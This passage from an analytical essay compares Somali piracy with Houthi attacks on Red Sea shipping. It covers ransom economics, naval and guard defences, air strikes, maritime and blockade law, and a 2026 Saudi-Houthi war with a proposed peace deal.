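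The measures probably worked together, because an expedition makes money only if it gets past all of them. Investors needed a ransom from only about one expedition in 37, or 2.7%, to break even. At the peak, about one attack in five succeeded. Suppose each expedition makes one attack. If guards protect half of the ships, the success rate drops from 20% to 10%, and piracy still pays very well. If navies also stop half of the expeditions before they attack, it drops to 5%. If speed and razor wire then halve the pirates' chances against the remaining ships, it drops to 2.5% and the investors lose money.

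Those halves are invented, and real investors also had to pay for guarding a captured ship. But the arithmetic shows how piracy could survive several years of patrols and then collapse within months once shipowners added their own defences. On the evidence, ship protection did the most to reduce piracy, partly because warships had already made each expedition harder.

The navies and guards did not remove the pirates' sanctuary or their financiers' savings. After piracy declined, Shortland warned in The Conversation that young men would try piracy again once the navies left and ships stopped carrying guards. SafeSeas' *The Decline of Somali Piracy* also expressed doubt that the success would last. By late August 2026 the IMO had recorded at least 15 attacks off Somalia that year, the most since 2013, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish, Somali forces free hijacked vessel from pirates*.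 The pirates made three of their seizures during the south-west monsoon, normally their quiet season.

### The cost of suppressing piracy

Shortland estimated that fighting piracy cost about $3 billion a year, almost all of it spent at sea, while pirates took in about $50 million a year from 2008 to 2012. That is $60 spent on defence for every dollar of ransom. Even in 2011, the pirates' best year, the ratio would have been about 20 to one.

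However, ransoms are a poor measure of what the defence was worth, because pirates earned them in spite of the patrols and would presumably have earned more without them. Pirates also harmed crews and caused waste for shippers that Besley and colleagues put at several times the pirates' income. Comparing ransoms with defence spending better shows how much cost the pirates could impose, since a few thousand men with skiffs and rifles made governments and companies spend billions.

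Guards accounted for a modest share of the overall cost. If 20,000 ships a year crossed the area and 40% of them paid $45,000 for a team of guards, the total would be $360 million, about as much as the EU mission cost.

Naval patrols also had to overcome a free-rider problem, because safe seas benefit even those who contribute nothing. According to *The Conversation*'s account of the decline, they managed this partly because the pirates had gone after the ships of every big shipping company and of Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States, the Security Council's permanent members, which gave each its own reason to act. The United States set up a Contact Group to coordinate the work and chose who would lead its committees. EU and NATO membership put pressure on governments to take part, and 18 member states sent ships. Somali authorities allowed foreign forces to fight pirates in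 their waters and on land, and helped to run prisons that donors paid for.

### The guards on the *Lutuf*

Pirates hijacked the *Lutuf* on 17 August 2026. Maritime tracking reports cited by ABC News listed two Serbian security guards among the ten people aboard, which seems to contradict the claim that pirates do not capture guarded ships. The reports do not say whether the guards were armed.

The claim covers only armed guards. Pirates captured the tanker *Liquid Velvet* on 31 October 2011 with a "security advisor" aboard, but he had no weapon. The *Lutuf*'s guards may also have been unarmed. Garowe Online's *Türkiye Stops Short of Denying Deadly Puntland Coastal Strikes* (2026) reports that the ship was about 3.5 nautical miles from shore when pirates took it. That is well inside Somali territorial waters, where private guards usually need the coastal state's permission to carry weapons.

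They may also have been there mainly to watch the cargo. ABC News' *Pirates hijack cargo ship carrying Turkish weapons off Somalia's coast, official says* (2026) cites a Somali official who said the ship was carrying arms from Turkey. Later reports gave its destination as a Turkish military training base in Mogadishu.

If the two men did have guns, pirates have now beaten an armed team, so armed guards are not infallible. But that would be one failure, by a team half the usual size, against years in which armed teams protected thousands of voyages. An owner deciding whether to hire guards should worry more about how many to hire and whether they can keep their weapons when the ship is near shore.

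### The air strikes near Garacad

The day after the hijacking, a strike near Garmaal, on the same stretch of Puntland's coast, killed four people and wounded two in a small boat. The boat was reportedly returning from delivering supplies to the *Lutuf*. Puntland complained of another strike near Garacad on 20 August. On 23 August a missile hit a boat near Jiifle, where the pirates had moved the ship. The district mayor said nine people had died, and a resident who went to the site saw eight badly burned bodies.

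Early reports described the first victims as suspected pirates, but relatives said they were fishermen. WardheerNews' *Puntland Accuses Turkey of Airstrikes Along Its Coast* (2026) quotes a resident who knew some of the dead at Jiifle as fishermen but could not say why they were at sea. The same man could be both, since pirates use fishing boats and buy supplies from coastal villages.

Nobody claimed the strikes. Puntland's deputy security minister, Abdirahman Yusuf Dujana, blamed Turkey but gave no evidence that others could check. Turkish helicopters and drones had been watching the ship, and Turkey's foreign ministry told the BBC only that it had "no information". According to allAfrica's *Somalia Says It Is Aware of Military Operations Off Puntland Coast* (2026), Somalia's state minister for defence said the federal government was aware of the operations and that it alone could authorise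 them, but he did not name the forces involved.

Somalia's defence ministry said that 14 pirates died in the ten-day Turkish and Somali operation to free the *Lutuf*. Schuler (2026) notes in *Turkish-Somali Forces Free Hijacked Cargo Ship Off Somalia* that the ministry did not explain how they died. The two strikes with reported deaths killed about 13 people, so the ministry was probably counting the men in the boats, some of whom may have been fishermen. Turkey most likely carried out the strikes, but neither government has admitted to them.

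Striking supply boats puts pressure on pirates without the danger of storming a ship with hostages aboard. A local elder confirmed in Associated Press' *Turkish vessel freed after seizure by pirates, Somali officials say* (2026) that the crew went free, although a ransom may have helped. But a supply boat looks much like any other boat on that coast. Puntland warned that operations that harmed civilians could damage its cooperation with foreign navies, which need its police to make arrests ashore. Puntland's own forces soon raided suspected pirates in Garacad, killing one and capturing two, according to WardheerNews' *Puntland Escalates Anti-Piracy Campaign* (2026).

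EU forces had freed a smaller vessel that spring without reporting any deaths. EUNAVFOR's *ATALANTA LIBERATES IRANIAN-FLAGGED VESSEL HIJACKED OFF THE COAST OF SOMALIA* describes how pirates seized the dhow *Alwaseemi* on 24 March, 400 nautical miles east of Mogadishu. Ships and aircraft followed it towards land while Somali police waited ashore, and on 5 April the pirates gave it up.

Once pirates had anchored a merchant ship, though, the EU force mostly supported others. EUNAVFOR reports that it issued warnings, stayed in contact with companies, escorted the *Sward* after its release and moved its flagship closer to help the wounded from the *Honour 25*, where five crew members died in the rescue. Puntland's police carried out both September raids. In the successful one, on the *Sibu 1*, they arrested up to 21 suspects and killed one.

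### Escorts and interceptors in the Red Sea

Guards with rifles cannot stop a missile, so merchant ships in the Red Sea depended on warships. In December 2023 the United States announced Operation Prosperity Guardian, a coalition to protect shipping from the Houthis. France, Italy and Spain preferred not to put their warships under American command. Saudi Arabia and Egypt were not on the coalition's published member list, although the attacks threatened Egypt's revenue from the Suez Canal. In February 2024 the European Union launched Operation Aspides, which escorts ships and shoots down weapons but does not attack targets on land.

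The warships were good at shooting down drones and missiles. On 9 January 2024 the Houthis launched one of their largest attacks, and American and British forces destroyed 18 drones, two cruise missiles and a ballistic missile, according to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. Nobody reported any damage. Yet traffic through the strait fell by 38% that month. Shipowners could see that the defence had worked, but also that their ships would still be sailing into a battle.

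#### The price of an interceptor

By January 2025 the US Navy had fired about 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 interceptors in 15 months of fighting in the region. An SM-2 costs roughly $2 million and an SM-6 roughly $4 million, so the total was about $560 million. Estimates of the cost of a Houthi attack drone range from a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of dollars.

An interceptor's price should be weighed against the damage it may prevent. Critics often compare it with the drone's price instead, which makes the defence look absurd. Suppose a drone would do $4 million of damage if it hit an $80 million ship. A $2 million interceptor is worth firing if the drone has more than a 50% chance of hitting. For a missile that could destroy the ship, the threshold falls to 2.5%. Counting the lives of the crew, or of several hundred sailors on a warship, makes the case for firing much stronger.

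The number of interceptors was a more serious limit than their price. American factories were making only about 125 SM-6s a year, so 80 of them equalled nearly eight months of production. The Houthis could replace a drone much faster than that. The navy also wanted the same missiles for a possible war with China. Warships sometimes used guns or cheaper missiles against drones, but a captain has to let a drone come closer before using these weapons.

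Escorts were scarce too. Aspides usually had about three warships at a time, while around 30 merchant ships a day were still using the strait. In September 2026 the EU said again that it needed more ships, according to MarineLink. The United States was giving ships some air cover at Hormuz but none in the Red Sea, which made Hormuz easier at the time, according to Pankaj Khanna, who runs the shipping group Heidmar. Insurers still quoted 6% to 9% of a ship's value for Hormuz, far more than for a Red Sea tanker with no Saudi link. The Houthis had promised not to attack such tankers.

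### The air strikes on Yemen

The United States and Britain began bombing the Houthis on 12 January 2024. On the first night they hit more than 60 targets, including radars, launch sites and weapons stores. Britain joined five rounds of strikes by the end of May, and the United States carried out many more alone. In October 2024 the United States sent B-2 bombers against underground weapons stores.

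These strikes did not stop the attacks. In June 2024, after five months of bombing, there were about twice as many incidents per passage as in December 2023. The strikes must have destroyed some weapons, and the Houthis might have attacked more often without the bombing, but shipowners needed the danger to fall.

The second American campaign was much heavier. Operation Rough Rider hit more than 1,000 targets, or about 20 a day, between 15 March 2025 and a truce on 6 May. Central Command said in late April that Houthi ballistic missile launches had fallen by 69% and attack drone launches by 55%. These figures came from the force doing the bombing, and most of the launches were aimed at American warships or Israel. The campaign could not reduce attacks on merchant ships, because the Houthis had not attacked one since November 2024.

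It also cost more than $1 billion, according to American news organisations. In about six weeks, the Houthis shot down seven Reaper surveillance drones, each worth around $30 million. Their cheap weapons had usually used up costly missiles, but here they destroyed costly aircraft.

The campaign also killed civilians. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, counted at least 224 deaths. Houthi health officials said that a strike on the fuel port of Ras Isa on 17 April killed at least 74 people, and that a strike on a detention centre in Saada eleven days later killed 68 African migrants. The Houthis control access to both places and gain from high figures, but the attacks did happen. The United States said it had bombed Ras Isa to cut off the Houthis' fuel income.

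Two months after the truce, the Houthis sank the *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C*. All of these operations had little effect on cargo traffic in the strait, according to ship counts by Lloyd's List.

| Month | Action against the Houthis | Passages through the strait |
|---|---|---:|
| December 2023 | Warships intercept missiles and drones | 2,088 |
| January 2024 | Interception continues; air strikes begin | 1,299 |
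| June 2024 | Interception, EU escorts and air strikes | 927 |
| July 2025 | American strikes have ended; EU escorts continue | About 950 |
| November 2025 | EU escorts continue; the Houthis suspend their campaign | 1,128 |

Container lines began to return in large numbers only in mid-2026, after months without an attack on a merchant ship, and they kept returning while the Houthis advanced along the coast. Shipowners seem to have responded to what the Houthis did and whom they threatened, and hardly at all to how many launchers the navies had destroyed.

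### Why navies did better against pirates

Pirates have to board a ship, so they spend the last few minutes of their approach in an open boat within rifle range, and then have to climb. A Houthi crew can fire a missile from a truck hundreds of kilometres inland and drive away. The defender then has a few minutes, sometimes less, to hit a small, fast target. This takes a modern warship, and most merchant ships never have one nearby.

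Pirates also need far more successes than the Houthis. A failed boarding earns nothing, so if defences cut the pirates' success rate by nine tenths, from 20% to 2%, their investors lose money. If warships also stopped nine tenths of Houthi weapons, and the Houthis fired 20 in a month, they would still hit two ships, and even a missile that misses can frighten owners and insurers. In the first nine months of their campaign, the Houthis damaged only about five ships a month, which was enough to keep most container lines away.

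Pirates hijacked ships for profit, and their financiers could invest elsewhere when hijacking stopped making money. The Houthis, by contrast, wanted to harm Israel, and US bombing may have helped them present themselves at home as defenders of the Palestinians. They could also replace lost fighters from a population of millions. Courts could not deter them with the threat of prison, because the Houthis ran the police where they lived.

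The Houthis also faced a weaker coalition than the Somali pirates did, partly because of whose ships they banned. The pirates had united the major powers against them by attacking everyone's ships. The Houthis put pressure on shipowners with bans that left most Chinese and Russian ships free to pass, so neither country had much reason to help the United States bomb Yemen.

Foreign forces also had less local help against the Houthis than against the pirates. Somali authorities welcomed foreign forces, at least until the strikes of August 2026. Yemen's recognised government would have done the same, but it did not control the coast from which the Houthis were firing.

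### Was the campaign against the Houthis too short?

Some people argue that the Red Sea campaigns don't show that force fails, because nobody used enough of it. In 2024, weeks often passed between the joint American and British strikes, which gave the Houthis time to move and hide their weapons. In 2025 the United States bombed much harder but stopped after 52 days. If launches really had fallen by more than half, another few months of bombing might have reduced them much further. Patrols against the pirates also seemed to be failing after three years, shortly before hijackings collapsed.

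The comparison with piracy is weaker than it looks, because the change in 2011 and 2012 was that shipowners added guards, not that patrols lasted longer. Merchant ships have no equivalent defence against missiles. A Saudi-led coalition also bombed the Houthis for seven years before the 2022 truce, and the Houthis ended that war with better missiles than they had at the start. Launches can fall because an army has lost its weapons or because it is saving them, and the Houthis were still able to sink two ships within nine weeks of the last American strike.

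Rashad al-Alimi, the leader of Yemen's recognised government, said in January 2024 that strikes from the air and sea would not be enough, and asked for help to retake the coast. Ground forces had retaken parts of it before. They drove the Houthis off the island of Perim in 2015 and reached the edge of Hodeidah in 2018, then halted under a UN-brokered agreement because a battle for the port could have cut off food to millions of people. Losing Hodeidah would have deprived the Houthis of customs revenue and their best launching sites for small boats, but they could still have fired missiles with a range of 1,700 kilometres from the mountains.

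## Political gains and legal standing without recognition

The Houthis have survived years of bombing and govern most Yemenis, yet almost no state accepts them as Yemen's government. Iran, which accepted a Houthi ambassador in 2019, is the main exception. Recognition is acceptance by states that a body may lawfully govern, tax, blockade or make treaties. Yemen's recognised government lost the capital in 2014, but unlike the Houthis, it holds the country's UN seat and can invite foreign armies to fight on Yemeni soil.

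Saudi Arabia can point to an invitation from Yemen's recognised government when it bombs Sanaa. That government can also call an Iranian airliner's flight to Sanaa illegal if only the Houthis have permitted it. A dispute over one such flight restarted the war in July 2026.

Somali pirates had much less need of recognition, because a shipowner will pay a ransom to anyone who can release the ship.

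### Piracy in the law of the sea

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines piracy as illegal violence, detention or robbery "committed for private ends" by people on one private ship or aircraft against another ship. The attack must happen on the high seas or elsewhere outside any state's jurisdiction. Any country's navy may arrest the pirates, and that country's courts may try them. For most other crimes at sea, a navy needs the consent of the flag state.

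The definition requires two craft, so passengers who take over their own ship are not pirates. Palestinian gunmen did this on the cruise liner *Achille Lauro* in 1985. Governments responded with a separate treaty in 1988, which makes it a crime to seize or damage a ship by force whatever the motive. States that have joined it must prosecute or extradite suspects they find on their territory.

The law also depends on distance from shore. Within 12 nautical miles of the coast, the same attack is armed robbery at sea, and other states need the coastal state's permission to act against it.

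| Attack | Is it piracy under the 1982 convention? |
|---|---|
| Somalis in skiffs board a tanker 100 nautical miles from land | Yes |
| Somalis seize the *Lutuf* about 3.5 nautical miles from shore (2026) | No, it is armed robbery in Somali waters |
| Houthi commandos land on the *Galaxy Leader* by helicopter (2023) | Disputed, because their aim was political |
| A Houthi crew on land fires a missile at a passing ship | No, because there is no attacking ship or aircraft |

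Lawyers disagree about what "private ends" means in the definition of piracy. On the traditional reading, the phrase excludes political violence. But in 2013 an American appeals court held that Sea Shepherd, a group that rammed Japanese whaling ships, could be guilty of piracy because private ends include moral and philosophical aims as well as financial ones. On that reading, the men who seized the *Galaxy Leader* could not escape a piracy charge just because they acted for Gaza.

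The Houthis fit the legal definition of piracy badly. They have an army, courts and a treasury, so it is odd to treat their commandos as private persons. Even if they are, the Houthis' missile attacks fall outside the definition. A foreign navy therefore cannot simply arrest the attackers as pirates. That does not make the attacks lawful, and states may still defend their ships.

### Who may declare a blockade

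A blockade stops ships of every nationality from entering or leaving an enemy's ports. Under the customary law of naval warfare, a state at war may impose one if it announces the blockade, applies it impartially and has enough force to make it effective. It may not block neutral ports or impose a blockade solely to starve civilians.

Rebels traditionally gained this right only when other states recognised them as a party to a war. Britain recognised the Confederate States as a party to the war in 1861, so it treated Confederate cruisers that captured Union merchant ships as warships rather than pirates. States have largely stopped granting this recognition, and the Houthis have not received it.

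The Houthis' rules would have failed the other tests for a lawful blockade anyway. From 2023 to 2025 they chose targets partly by the owner's nationality, and attacked ships that were not going to Israel. Their 2026 embargo looks more like a blockade, since it covers any ship that calls at a Saudi port, but Saudi oil kept leaving through the north of the Red Sea. Recognition would not have let them close the Bab el-Mandeb to everyone either, because foreign ships have a right of passage through international straits that coastal states may not suspend.

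Two attacks on 11 August 2026 show how much recognition matters. A projectile killed four men on the *Tihamah*, a small cargo ship anchored near Perim, and a missile struck the container ship *Vela Nova* off Pakistan. MarineLink's *Four Killed in Houthi-Backed Red Sea Attack* (2026) cites a newspaper report that an American helicopter had fired at the *Vela Nova*'s rudder after the ship tried to evade the US blockade of Iran-linked shipping. If the report is right, the ship was the twelfth that American forces had attacked since April. The United States can defend such an attack as the enforcement of a blockade by a state at war, though lawyers may dispute whether the war itself is legal. The Houthis cannot make that argument because they are not recognized as a state.

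### The authority each group claimed

Somalia had no coastguard, and Somali pirates presented themselves as one. In 2008 a group seized the *Faina*, a Ukrainian-operated ship carrying tanks. The group's spokesman, Sugule Ali, told The New York Times that the real sea bandits were foreigners who fished illegally and dumped waste in Somali waters. "Think of us like a coast guard," he said. Pirate groups took names such as the National Volunteer Coast Guard, and some called ransoms fines.

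Part of this claim has a legal basis. A coastal state controls fishing up to 200 nautical miles out, and its officials may board and fine foreign trawlers. But the state must authorise those officials, and they must release the boat and crew promptly once the owner posts a reasonable bond. The *Faina* was not fishing, and its captors held it for more than four months.

The Houthis call their fighters the Yemeni Armed Forces and speak as the government of Yemen. From 2023 they said they were enforcing an embargo on Israel until it ended its war in Gaza and let in aid. A state can refuse to trade with a country it accuses of atrocities and can close its own ports to that country's ships, but it has no right to sink other countries' merchant ships for trading there.

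In July 2026 the Houthis' spokesman declared a maritime embargo on Saudi Arabia "based on the equation of 'an eye for an eye'", according to CNA's *Yemen's Iran-backed Houthis announce maritime blockade of Saudi Arabia* (2026). The Houthis said they were responding to a Saudi siege of Yemen, but Saudi Arabia denies there is one.

The complaint of a "siege" has substance, although the word exaggerates, since food and fuel were still reaching Hodeidah. The Saudi-led coalition imposed an air and sea blockade in 2015, according to ABC News' *Yemen at risk of getting dragged back into war* (2026). It had the consent of the recognised government, which may lawfully close its own ports and airspace. That consent made no practical difference to people in Sanaa who needed medical treatment abroad.

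### What the Security Council authorised

In June 2008 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1816, which let foreign navies pursue pirates into Somali territorial waters and use "all necessary means" against them. In December, Resolution 1851 extended this to operations on land. Both required the consent of Somalia's transitional government, which had this power because other states recognised it, although it controlled little of the country. The Council renewed the permission until March 2022, then let it lapse. After that, foreign forces had to rely on an invitation from Somalia.

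The Council's resolutions on the Houthis gave states less freedom to use force than its resolutions on Somali piracy. Resolution 2216 of April 2015 demanded that the Houthis leave Sanaa and banned the supply of arms to them. Resolution 2722 of January 2024 demanded that they stop attacking ships and free the *Galaxy Leader*. Eleven members voted for it, while China, Russia, Algeria and Mozambique abstained. The resolution noted that states have the right to defend their vessels but did not authorise attacks on Yemen. When the United States and Britain began bombing two days later, they relied on the general right of self-defence.

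Russia and China had voted to authorize force against the pirates but would not do so against the Houthis, who mostly spared Russian and Chinese ships.

### When a payment is unlawful

Paying a ransom to pirates is usually legal. In a 2011 case about the tanker *Bunga Melati Dua*, England's Court of Appeal held that such a payment was neither illegal nor against public policy. The ruling mattered to shipowners worldwide because many of them insure in London under English law.

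Paying a ransom is legally riskier if the money reaches someone under sanctions. A 2010 American order on Somalia named two pirate leaders and prohibited Americans from dealing with them. The United States listed al-Shabaab as a terrorist organisation in 2008, so a ransom paid at Harardhere, where the group took a share, carried a serious legal risk. Since 2015 British law has also barred insurers from reimbursing a ransom that they know or have reason to suspect went to terrorists.

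Paying the Houthis carries much more legal risk than paying Somali pirates. The United States put the Houthis on two terrorism lists in January 2021, and a new administration removed them within weeks. That administration restored one listing in February 2024, which blocks their assets and bars Americans from dealing with them. In March 2025 the United States also put them back on its list of foreign terrorist organisations. Knowingly giving material support to a group on that list is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The law can apply to foreigners who have some link to the United States, such as a payment through an American bank. UN sanctions also forbid making money available to the Houthi leader, Abdul-Malik al-Houthi.

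A shipowner can therefore openly hire a London law firm to ransom a crew from pirates but would have to hide a payment to the Houthis for safe passage. This makes it harder for the Houthis to sell passage than to demand that an owner stop visiting a port, because the owner can obey that demand without paying them.

### What the attacks gained before 2026

#### Gaza

The Houthis demanded an end to the war in Gaza, and ceasefires began there in January and October 2025. The timing suggests that their attacks on shipping did little to bring about either one. When the January ceasefire began, they had not attacked a merchant ship for about two months. They sank two ships in July, three months before the October ceasefire.

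The Houthi attacks probably did not cause either Gaza ceasefire, though they may have added slightly to the outside pressure on Israel. The mediators built both agreements around an exchange of hostages and prisoners, and the Houthis took no part in the talks. The attacks had stopped nearly all trade at Eilat, Israel's small Red Sea port, but Israel's main ports are on the Mediterranean. Egypt, one of the mediators, wanted its canal revenue back, but it already had strong reasons to want the war on its border to end.

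#### The American truce of May 2025

Oman announced on 6 May 2025 that the United States and the Houthis had agreed not to attack each other. The United States stopped bombing Yemen, and the Houthis promised to leave American ships alone, including warships. President Trump said the Houthis had "capitulated". The Houthis denied this and continued to fire missiles at Israel, which the truce did not cover.

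The truce's terms favoured the Houthis. In January their shipping office had lifted its ban on American ships, threatening to restore it only if the United States attacked Yemen. The United States began bombing in March, in a campaign that cost more than $1 billion, and the truce returned both sides roughly to what the Houthis had offered beforehand. The truce did not protect other countries' ships, and the Houthis sank two of them in July.

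American officials could reply that the bombing destroyed weapons and made the Houthis' promise more reliable. The Houthis also had good reason to want the bombing to stop, having lost launchers and fuel facilities. But they attacked no merchant ships that spring, so such attacks cannot have forced the United States to settle. The Houthis gained the truce by surviving, shooting down expensive drones and continuing to fire at American warships, while Washington saw no quick end to the campaign.

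#### Standing at home

Before the Gaza war, public employees in Houthi territory were complaining openly about unpaid salaries. After the attacks on ships began, the Houthis held huge weekly rallies for the Palestinians, whose cause is popular across Yemen. The UN panel of experts estimated that the Houthis had 350,000 fighters in 2024, up from 220,000 in 2022.

The campaign probably helped recruitment, but these figures do not show how popular the Houthis are. Some of the increase may have come before November 2023. Many men join for food or pay, and some under pressure. The Houthis arrested dozens of UN and aid workers from 2024 onwards, and nobody can safely publish an unfavourable opinion poll in Sanaa. The attacks did let the Houthis answer critics by accusing them of siding with Israel.

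#### Talks with Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia and the Houthis were already close to a settlement when the attacks on shipping began. Saudi officials had visited Sanaa in April 2023, and a Houthi delegation went to Riyadh that September. In December the UN announced a roadmap that included a ceasefire across Yemen, payment of public salaries and renewed oil exports. The deal had mostly been negotiated before the attacks, so they cannot explain it. They probably helped to prevent it, since they made it harder for other governments to support payments to the Houthis. The UN envoy, Hans Grundberg, later blamed regional escalation for derailing the roadmap.

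The Houthis had a clearer success in July 2024. The recognised government's central bank was trying to cut off banks in Sanaa from the international banking system, and Abdul-Malik al-Houthi threatened to attack Saudi banks, airports and ports in response. Within weeks the government cancelled the measures and agreed to more flights from Sanaa, reportedly under Saudi pressure.

Here the threat very likely caused the result. The demand was small, Saudi Arabia could get it met quickly, and the Houthis did not have to fire anything. Eight months of attacks on ships may have made the threat more believable, but Saudi Arabia already knew that the Houthis could hit it, because they had set fire to an oil depot in Jeddah in 2022.

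### The war with Saudi Arabia from July 2026

#### From an airport to an embargo

Early in July 2026, an Iranian plane carried a Houthi delegation to Tehran for the funeral of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. As it returned on 13 July, air strikes hit Sanaa airport, and the plane landed elsewhere. Yemen's recognised government said its own forces had struck the airport to keep the plane out, according to Al-Monitor's *Yemen’s Houthis accuse Saudi Arabia of striking Sanaa airport* (2026). The Houthis blamed Saudi Arabia and fired missiles and drones at Abha airport in the kingdom's south. Nobody reported casualties.

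Ahmed Nagi, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told the Associated Press that the Houthis were testing a red line. A direct flight without the coalition's approval would have shown that they controlled their own airspace. He said they might raise their demands if they succeeded. The next day, the Houthis warned airlines to avoid Saudi airspace until the restrictions on Sanaa airport ended, according to Press TV's *Yemen warns airlines to avoid Saudi airspace until Sanaa blockade is lifted* (2026).

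The National's *Saudi Arabia rejects Houthi ‘maritime embargo’ threat* (2026) reported that the Houthis declared the maritime embargo on 20 July and that Saudi Arabia rejected it. The Houthis then warned that they could target, anywhere within range, any ship that called at a Saudi port. Arab News' *Why are the Houthis miscalculating this time around?* (2026) counted four tankers that turned back on 21 July, one more than Reuters counted. Five more changed course the next day.

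#### Attacks on ships

Late on 22 July a missile struck the Saudi tanker *Encelia* near the port of Jizan and started a fire at the bow. Saudi state media confirmed this, but nobody confirmed the Houthis' claim that they had also attacked the *Layla* (Offshore Engineer, *Houthis Claim Attack on Saudi Tankers in Red Sea*, 2026). On 5 August the Houthis claimed to have fired ballistic missiles at two more Saudi tankers within hours of each other (Al Bawaba, *Houthis target two Saudi oil tankers within hours*, 2026). On 17 August they claimed an attack on a Saudi military ship and four escorts.

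The Egyptian-owned *Tihamah* did not fit the embargo. The security firm Ambrey noted that it had no Saudi owner or operator. The attack killed three Pakistanis and an Indonesian. A drone then injured three coastguards who were trying to reach the crew, according to Yemeni military sources. Yemen's transport ministry blamed the Houthis, who did not claim the attack.

The *Tihamah* had left Mokha, then a government port, three days earlier. Arab News' *Why Houthi attacks on Mokha raise the stakes for Red Sea shipping* (2026) describes how the Houthis bombarded Mokha that month and forced the port to suspend operations. If they did attack the *Tihamah*, they were probably fighting their rivals in Yemen rather than enforcing the embargo. Shipowners relying on the declared rule would have had no warning of such an attack.

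An average of 32 ships a day passed through the strait in early August, down from 50 before the embargo, according to the data firm Kpler. Lloyd's List Intelligence found a smaller fall of 10% over longer periods, but by both measures most traffic continued.

#### The battle for the coast

After the Houthis overran the coast beside the strait in September, Saudi Arabia reportedly proposed a short truce and direct talks through Oman. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi Arabia reportedly seeking two-week ceasefire, talks with Houthis* attributes this claim to *Al Akhbar*, a Lebanese newspaper affiliated with Hezbollah. Hezbollah is an ally of the Houthis, so the newspaper had a motive to show Saudi Arabia as the weaker side.

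No truce followed. On 5 October government forces, with heavy Saudi air support, retook most of the coast up to the edge of Mokha, according to Ghobari and Azhari's *Yemeni government forces drive Houthis from Bab el-Mandeb Strait* (2026). On 15 November southern forces left the area to protect Aden, ending the six-week counteroffensive. The Levant Files' *Aden's Western Gate Is Open* (2026) reports that Houthi gains around the inland city of Taiz had already undermined it.

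Al-Qadhi (2026) argues in *How Geography Has Changed the War in Yemen* that the war now depends on who can project power over the strait. That is true for the armies, but the Houthis did not need to hold the shore to threaten ships. Tankers turned back in July, when the government still held the coast beside the strait. In September, the Houthis mainly gained a closer position and the ability to threaten Aden.

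#### Ports, airports and office towers

By autumn both sides were attacking each other's economies. Deadly strikes on Riyadh's main airport in October led airlines to cancel most international flights. On 19 November the Houthis struck the city's tallest skyscraper. Saudi Arabia postponed or cancelled several international events, including football's Asian Cup, according to Reuters' *Houthis Order Ships to Leave Saudi Red Sea Ports After Hodeidah Airstrikes* (2026).

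On 20 November the coalition bombed Hodeidah, though the Houthis had threatened to hit Saudi ports if it did. The coalition said it had destroyed weapons-smuggling facilities, and a Yemeni government minister said the port was still working. The Houthis told shipping companies to move their vessels out of Saudi Arabia's Red Sea ports at once and told workers to leave. They also warned airlines to stay out of Saudi airspace, except near Mecca and Medina, where an attack would have outraged Muslims around the world.

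The same exchange took place on 29 November at Ras Isa, the Houthis' main fuel port. The coalition told civilians to leave, then said it had destroyed five "operational capabilities" there. The Houthis again ordered ships out of Saudi ports and claimed attacks on Jeddah port and two gas facilities in the east. Saudi Arabia had not confirmed the attacks when MarineLink's *Houthis Claim Attacks on Saudi Arabia's Jeddah Port, Gas Facilities* (2026) appeared the next day.

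On 5 December the Saudi-led coalition confirmed that a ballistic missile had struck a pier at Farasan, a Saudi island port in the Red Sea. The coalition launched a response while the Houthis threatened to strike Riyadh, according to *Saudi-led coalition launches response as Houthis threaten strikes targeting Riyadh* (Cheriyan, 2026).

#### The seven-point offer

On 29 November Mahdi al-Mashat, who heads the Houthis' supreme political council, disclosed terms that he said Oman had passed to Saudi Arabia. The Levant Files' *Houthis Reveal Seven-Point Peace Proposal to Saudi Arabia Through Oman* (2026) lists them:

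- a ceasefire between the two countries and within Yemen
- open airports on both sides
- open seaports on both sides
- Yemeni oil exports, with the proceeds paying public salaries throughout the country
- the release of all prisoners
- an end to measures that hurt either country's citizens
- a rule that breaking any one provision breaks the whole agreement

*Yemen's Ansar Allah Offers Saudi Arabia Ceasefire Proposal Through Oman* (DeCamp, 2026) describes the central exchange as a mutual lifting of blockades. Saudi Arabia had restricted Yemen's ports and airports since 2015, whereas the Houthis began their campaign against Saudi ports and airports in July. That campaign created a harm the Houthis could offer to stop in return for an end to the Saudi restrictions.

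Much of the rest resembles the UN's 2023 roadmap. After more than four months of war, the Houthis were asking for roughly what they had nearly obtained before attacking any ships.

The last provision is meant to make the promises believable, because neither side could keep the parts it liked and break the others. But it could also wreck the agreement, since Yemen has many militias and a single unauthorised attack on one front would give either side a reason to close the ports again. The published terms include no timetable and no arbiter to decide who broke them.

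Saudi Arabia had not accepted by early December. The coalition's spokesman, Turki al-Maliki, said the war could end quickly if the Houthis accepted the UN roadmap and negotiated with Yemen's recognised government. Recognition was part of the dispute, because the Houthis wanted an agreement between Saudi Arabia and "Yemen", meaning themselves, while Riyadh wanted them to bargain as one Yemeni party among several. The recognised government's leader, Rashad al-Alimi, promised to fight on until it had restored state authority.

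### Why Saudi Arabia did not give in

The same Houthi threat worked in 2024 but failed in 2026, even though the Houthis were doing far more damage by then. One reason is that they demanded more the second time. Saudi Arabia could get the bank measures cancelled with little harm to itself, but giving up control of Yemen's airspace would let Iranian planes land in Sanaa, possibly with weapons.

Nagi's point about rising demands also matters. Let *C* be what a concession costs Saudi Arabia, *H* the cost of continued attacks, and *q* the chance that the Houthis return with a new demand and the same threat. If Saudi Arabia would face the full cost *H* again in that case, it should give in only when

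*C* < (1 − *q*)*H*

Suppose, using invented figures, that continued attacks would cost Saudi Arabia $20 billion. If the Houthis were certain to keep their word, Saudi Arabia should concede anything worth less than that. If there is a 75% chance that they will come back for more, the limit falls to $5 billion. Heavier attacks can therefore fail, because they raise *H* (the cost of continued attacks), but an attacker that advances on Aden while demanding open airports also raises *q* (the chance that it will come back for more).

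The attacks also drew in other countries. Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Turkey signed a collective security agreement in August, and in late November Pakistan decided to send personnel to help defend the kingdom. A member of the Houthis' political council responded that Yemen was ready to join the pact, according to Press TV's *Yemen sends ‘peace proposal’ to Oman, sets terms for ending reprisal strikes* (2026). The response claimed to speak for a state, but there is no sign that the three governments took up the offer.

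The two sides had exchanged fire a week before the embargo, so it did not start the war. But it turned a quarrel over one flight into a threat to Saudi Arabia's main remaining oil route and made compromise harder. The Houthis still have leverage because they can offer to stop attacks that are hurting the kingdom badly. So far it has brought them an expensive war and has not opened the airport.

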